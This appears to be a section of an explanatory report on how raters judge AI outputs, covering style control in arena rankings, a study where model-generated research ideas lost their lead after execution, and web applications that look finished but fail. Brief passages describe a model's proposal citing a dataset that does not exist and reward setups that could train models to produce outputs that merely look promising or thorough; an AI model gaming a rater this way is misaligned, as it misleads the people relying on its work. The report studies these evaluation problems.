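These are some of the changes in rank when Scale AI adjusted for each feature alone and for all three together:

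| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Some of these jumps look larger than they are. In this ranking, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose uncertainty ranges lie entirely above its own. A small change in scores can make several ranges stop overlapping and move a model down several places at once.

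Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, which would resemble Tan and colleagues' finding that participants rated answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait. But the company acknowledges that something else could explain the association. Compar:IA's votes also give a reason to doubt Scale AI's explanation, because delays caused by server congestion did not help an answer. Congestion delays an answer without improving it, whereas a model may also be slow because it is working through a difficult problem.

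Scale AI's own data suggest that extra reasoning sometimes improves answers. The company compared versions of Claude that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on difficult requests but had little advantage on easier ones, which were much more common. Adjusting for loading time lowered the reasoning versions' ranks. If the extra reasoning caused both the delay and a better answer, the adjustment partly penalized real quality.

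The case for adjusting for formatting is stronger when a model's plain formatting is partly a result of the set-up. When Scale AI requested answers directly from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the models did not consistently use Markdown, the simple code that an application turns into headings and lists, and Scale AI displayed whatever they returned. People who use these models through a different product might see tidier answers. An adjustment can estimate how the models would have done in the votes with ordinary formatting.

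### Removing merit along with bias

The main objection to these adjustments is that length and formatting can be part of quality, as LMSYS acknowledges. If longer answers tend to contain more useful content, the length coefficient includes the value of that content, and the adjustment subtracts it from the score of any model that writes long answers.

Users may also have asked for the style. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. They suggest that this happens when people type requests such as "Roast me", which a polite answer would fail to fulfill. An adjustment that treats harshness the same way in every conversation cannot account for such requests.

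Under style control, a developer could still gain or lose by adding one unit of length to every answer. If the extra text wins as many votes as added length usually does, the adjustment cancels the gain. If voters recognise it as padding and ignore it, the model gains no votes but still loses about 41 points in the adjusted ranking. If the extra text is unusually useful, the model wins more votes than added length usually does and keeps the surplus. Style control thus discourages padding, but it rewards longer answers only when they are more useful than average for their length.

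The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that analysts count. Neither style control nor sentiment control includes a confident tone, jargon or citations. Sentiment control can miss confidence because an answer can state a false claim with authority in a neutral tone. If confident answers are also longer, adjusting for length will remove only part of their advantage.

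The adjusted and unadjusted rankings are therefore useful for different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot may prefer the unadjusted ranking, which reflects how much people like the answers as they stand, including their length and layout. A researcher who wants to know which model gives better information may prefer the adjusted ranking. But that ranking estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same style, and it measures quality only to the extent that its other assumptions hold.

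### Changing the style at random

An experiment could measure the effect of style directly. After a model answers, the site would prepare a second version with the same content in a different style and randomly choose which one to show. Over many contests, both versions would face equally difficult requests and equally strong opponents, so any lasting difference in their win rates would come from the change in style.

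The result would show how much of a coefficient to subtract. Suppose the site adds one unit of length to randomly chosen answers without adding anything useful. If the padded answers win 56% of otherwise even contests, length has the full effect that the coefficient of 0.238 implies, and subtracting it removes only bias. If they win 50%, voters ignore padding, and the association in ordinary votes must come from something else, such as more complete answers. Subtracting 41 points would then remove only merit. If they win 53%, about half of the coefficient reflects a response to length itself.

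Formatting would be the easiest style to test, since a site can remove bold type or turn bullets into sentences while keeping nearly all the words. Length is harder to test, because extra sentences always add some content. Researchers would have to check that the additions are useless, and voters may recognise clumsy padding they would have overlooked in a model's natural writing. The result would therefore apply only to the kind of padding the researchers used.

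Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this experiment by rewriting answers to exaggerate particular features, including length and lists. On average, people slightly preferred the versions without the exaggeration, so longer answers in arenas may win partly because they contain more, rather than because people like length. But the rewrites may have exaggerated each feature more than models usually do, and the three people who judged each pair may have read more carefully than visitors to a public site.

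A style such as formatting may make an answer easier to read, so even a randomised trial would not show that people are wrong to prefer it. To separate this from bias, researchers could include answers they know to be right or wrong. If formatting helps readers, they should choose the right answer more often when both answers are formatted than when neither is. If it mainly makes answers look more capable, adding it to a wrong answer should win that answer more votes.

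## Testing the output before rating it

Blinding, separate scales and style control all let raters judge an output without using it. Raters can also test some outputs before rating them, by running a program, playing a game or carrying out a plan. They can then rate the result instead of guessing how well the output will work, a guess they might base on how skilled the output looks.

A research proposal is an extreme case, because most of its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

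### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ratings of the same research ideas before and after people carried them out. The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, in which reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than those of human experts. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve mathematical reasoning. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24.

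The 43 participants, all experienced researchers, named the topics they preferred. Each then received a randomly chosen idea on one of those topics, without learning its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know the source either, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

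| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts', before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Experts', after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Model's, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Model's, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Raters predicted effectiveness before the experiments and judged it from the results afterwards. A paper needs an overall score of about 6 to get into a major AI conference, so the average project from either source would have been rejected.

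Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored statistically significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures (p-values from 0.001 to 0.035). Afterwards, the experts' ideas scored higher on all four, but not significantly (p-values from 0.175 to 0.586). The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). The study is therefore good evidence that the model's ideas lost their lead, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

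These tests treat each idea as one data point. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality after the experiments, but not on novelty. The analysis by idea is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. If an experiment goes badly, all its reviewers read about the same bad result.

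Within each group, an idea's first score predicted its second poorly. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the model's ideas, but with only 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Both sets of scores are also noisy, because reviewers disagree and only one person carried out each idea. Noise weakens correlations, so first impressions may be more informative than they appear here.

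### Why the model's ideas lost their lead

Participants' changes to the ideas seem unlikely to explain the difference. The rules let participants change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Participants made an average of 2.9 changes to the experts' ideas and 3.1 to the model's. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10).

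In six ideas, all from the model, participants replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. Before the experiments, a reviewer had praised one of these ideas for its planned analysis by native speakers of different languages. Afterwards, another reviewer criticised the project for lacking a manual evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the difference between the two groups' falls in ratings grew slightly on every measure.

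These details do show how a proposal can look better than it is. Reviewers gave credit for a large study with native speakers, which is easy to propose. Another of the model's ideas called for a dataset that turned out not to exist. Naming a specific dataset can make a plan look well informed, and a reviewer may not discover that the dataset doesn't exist without trying to obtain it.

The quality of the participants' work is harder to rule out as a cause. Participants spent an average of 113 hours on the experts' ideas and 94 on the model's, a difference that Si and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation in a small sample. Reviewers gave the code the same average score in both groups, but scored the model's projects lower for technical soundness (4.73 versus 5.38). The model may have planned weaker experiments, or the people who received its ideas may have done somewhat worse work.

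Luck in the first round is an unlikely explanation. Ideas chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the second time because some of the high scores were lucky. Here, participants received ideas at random, regardless of how the ideas had scored.

Reviewers also applied a stricter standard after the experiments. They almost always considered the results and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had seldom mentioned. Before the experiments, some reviewers had assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One wrote that a proposal for reducing bias would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed.

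Suppose an idea deserves a 7 if it works and a 3 if it fails, and each outcome is equally likely. A reviewer who assumes it will work gives it a 7, but the average score after testing will be 5. The score falls by 2 points on average because the reviewer's rating left out the chance of failure. This would happen even if the reviewer had judged that chance perfectly and was not fooled by appearances.

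The drop in the overall score for the experts' ideas gives a rough estimate of how much the stricter standard mattered. That score fell by 0.63, compared with 1.98 for the model's ideas. If the stricter standard lowered both groups' scores equally, it explains about a third of the model's fall, and the other 1.35 points are specific to the model's ideas. On novelty, excitement and effectiveness, scores for the experts' ideas barely changed, so nearly all of the model's fall would be specific to its ideas.

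The standard may not, however, have affected both groups equally, because closer scrutiny lowers ratings more for badly planned experiments. But a bad plan is a real flaw, so if the first reviewers missed it more often in the model's ideas, they still overrated those ideas relative to the experts'. Why they did so is less clear, since nobody asked how skilled the author of each idea seemed. The reviewers may have been impressed by the author's apparent expertise, or too optimistic about unfamiliar methods.

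The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Reviewers may find it easier to recognise similar earlier work when they read a finished paper. They may also have rated an idea as less novel because its results disappointed them, which would be a halo effect. Projects whose effectiveness scores fell further tended to lose more on novelty (correlation 0.43), which fits both explanations. Testing gives raters better evidence of whether something works, but that evidence can also affect how they rate unrelated properties.

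*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs. The judge was apparently an AI model, and some of the rewrites might actually have worked better, so this result adds little to the evidence about human raters.

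### Web pages that look finished

Raters can test a web application in minutes, but they may still vote on its appearance, and a page can look finished when much of it does not work.

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic test in which an AI agent operates a generated web application and AI judges score its looks, its usability and how well it meets the request. The paper compares these scores with human votes on 197 pairs of applications from an internal copy of Arena's site for comparing AI-written code. The scores agreed with the votes on 85% of all pairs, and on 49 of the 50 pairs with the largest score differences.

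In the one exception, the rater preferred the more polished of two game pages, although its game crashed after the player entered it. The Sudoku puzzle on the other page worked. Liu and colleagues note that the vote does not show how the rater weighed looks against function. The rater may never have started the game, or may have seen it crash and still preferred the design. An accidental vote is unlikely, because six other people had reviewed the votes and corrected careless ones.

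One case in 50 doesn't show how often voters choose a page that looks better over one that works better. Looks make up a third of the total score, so the differences in such pairs partly cancel out, and the pairs tend to have similar total scores and fall outside the 50. The other 28 disagreements between the votes and the test were all in pairs with smaller differences, and some of them may have been similar cases.

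Looks were only a weak guide to whether an individual application was usable. The correlation between the two scores was 0.36, so differences in looks accounted for about 13% of the variation in usability. When Liu and colleagues averaged the scores across each model's applications, the correlation rose to 0.85. A model that usually makes attractive applications therefore tends to make usable ones, but a rater can't rely on looks to judge a single application. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because random errors by the AI judges would affect single scores more than averages.

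In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which appearance was almost no help in judging the output. They asked 15 models to make the same five changes to a school's website, and 13 produced a working result. The final pages looked nearly identical, but some models met all five requirements and others only one. One model's page failed to display the correct message and a count of zero after the user removed every saved article. A rater would notice this only by saving an article and then removing it.

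### Getting raters to use the application

Rating instructions can at least put function before looks. Dou and colleagues did this when they asked professionals with experience of building websites to compare applications made by their own model, WebCoder, with those of four other models. The raters did not know which model had made which application. For each requirement, they checked in this order:

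1. whether the required content was there
2. whether the functions gave the right results
3. whether there was visible evidence that the interactive parts responded correctly

Raters considered looks and overall usability only after that. An application that failed to start lost outright, and raters could declare a tie only if both applications met essentially the same requirements and neither looked clearly better.

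If raters follow this order, an attractive design can't make up for a missing function. Separate scales don't guarantee this, since a rater can still give a page a higher function score because they find it beautiful. But the raters in this study only saw screenshots and never used the applications. A screenshot may show a list after someone has filtered it, but not whether the other filters work. Judging by their comments, the raters disagreed mostly about such interactive features, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that only using the application can settle these disagreements.

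The results were inconclusive. WebCoder won 13 comparisons with the model it was trained from, lost 10 and tied 17. An AI judge that did operate the applications found a clearer difference, giving WebCoder an average score of 72.8 for meeting the requirements and the original model 64.8.

Another approach is to discard votes cast too soon for the voter to have tried the application. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* with votes from Arena, where visitors had asked two anonymous models to build the same website. They kept 6,858 votes cast between 60 seconds and 10 minutes after the models' final message. The median delay was 188 seconds, or about a minute and a half per website if visitors divided their time equally.

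This filter removes votes cast at a glance, but the remaining visitors may not have tested anything. Someone could admire a home page for three minutes or leave it open while doing something else. The researchers selected the votes afterwards, so they had not instructed visitors to use the websites. The dataset also leaves out ties and websites that failed to build, which makes it poorly suited to studying the most obvious failures.

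Indirect evidence suggests that these visitors responded to more than the home page. Chi and colleagues had AI judges predict the votes. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% correctly from the code alone, 67.6% when it also had a screenshot of the home page, and 69.1% when it also had a recording of an AI agent using the website. Across the methods they tried, recordings improved on screenshots most for simulations and games, which depend heavily on how they behave. However, a recording also shows what the other screens look like, so part of the improvement could come from appearance. The recordings did not improve the predictions of another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna.

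A stricter protocol would require raters to test both applications before voting. The site could list the main features the user requested and accept a vote only after the rater had tried each one in both applications and recorded whether it worked. In the Sudoku case, the rater would have discovered the crash before voting, so a vote for the polished page would have been a deliberate choice of design over function.

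Testing would still miss faults outside the listed tasks. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run their own tests, yet they accepted many wrong programs.

AI agents could do some of the testing for raters. Chi and colleagues collected games with known faults, mostly from users' complaints, and asked AI models which requirements each game failed to meet. Their best method had the model play the game as well as read its code. It identified 71.1% of the unmet requirements, compared with 63.0% from reading the code alone. Both methods correctly judged more than 90% of the requirements that were met. A rater could use the model's findings as a list of suspected faults to check, but not as proof that everything else works.

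Judging software by its behaviour can also change what a model learns. Chi and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to build websites, each with a different reward model, both trained on people's votes. One reward model scored the code alone, and the other scored only recordings of the website in use. The version trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the other, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3%. This may be because long code can seem thorough when the code is scored, but adds nothing to the score when only the result is. The researchers penalised failed builds in both versions, so the penalty alone does not explain the difference.

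### The cost of testing

Testing a research idea costs far more than rating it. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, or about $2,660 per idea, not counting computing costs. A review of the finished project took about 50 minutes and cost $50. Testing also required people who could run such experiments, and only 43 of the 66 they recruited finished. The researchers ended one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to supply the details of the method. The other participants left for personal reasons.

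Even at this expense, each idea got only one attempt. A good idea may fail because the person testing it makes a poor choice, so ranking individual ideas reliably would require several people to test each one.

Comparing two sources of ideas is cheaper, because developers can test a random sample and use it to correct the ratings of the rest:

corrected average = average first rating of all outputs + average change in the tested sample

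If a model produces 1,000 ideas with an average first rating of 5.4, and a random sample of them falls by an average of 2 points after testing, the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.4. The sample has to be random because the ideas that looked best at first would probably fall further. The correction does not identify which of the untested ideas are good, and in Si and colleagues' data, the first scores would have been little help with that.

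Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments to predict which new ideas will work. This would be much cheaper than testing, and the model would learn from results instead of reviewers' impressions. But it would still judge a new idea by its description. If developers used its predictions as a reward, they could end up training another model to write descriptions that merely look promising.

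Raters can't fully test some outputs before rating them. A poem is meant to be read, so once a rater has read it there is nothing further to test. Advice about a break-up may take months to have an effect. The outcome also depends on much besides the advice, so good advice can turn out badly, and one person's outcome is weak evidence of its quality. Raters can still check parts of these outputs, such as whether a suggested helpline exists, but they have to rely on their judgement of the text for the rest.
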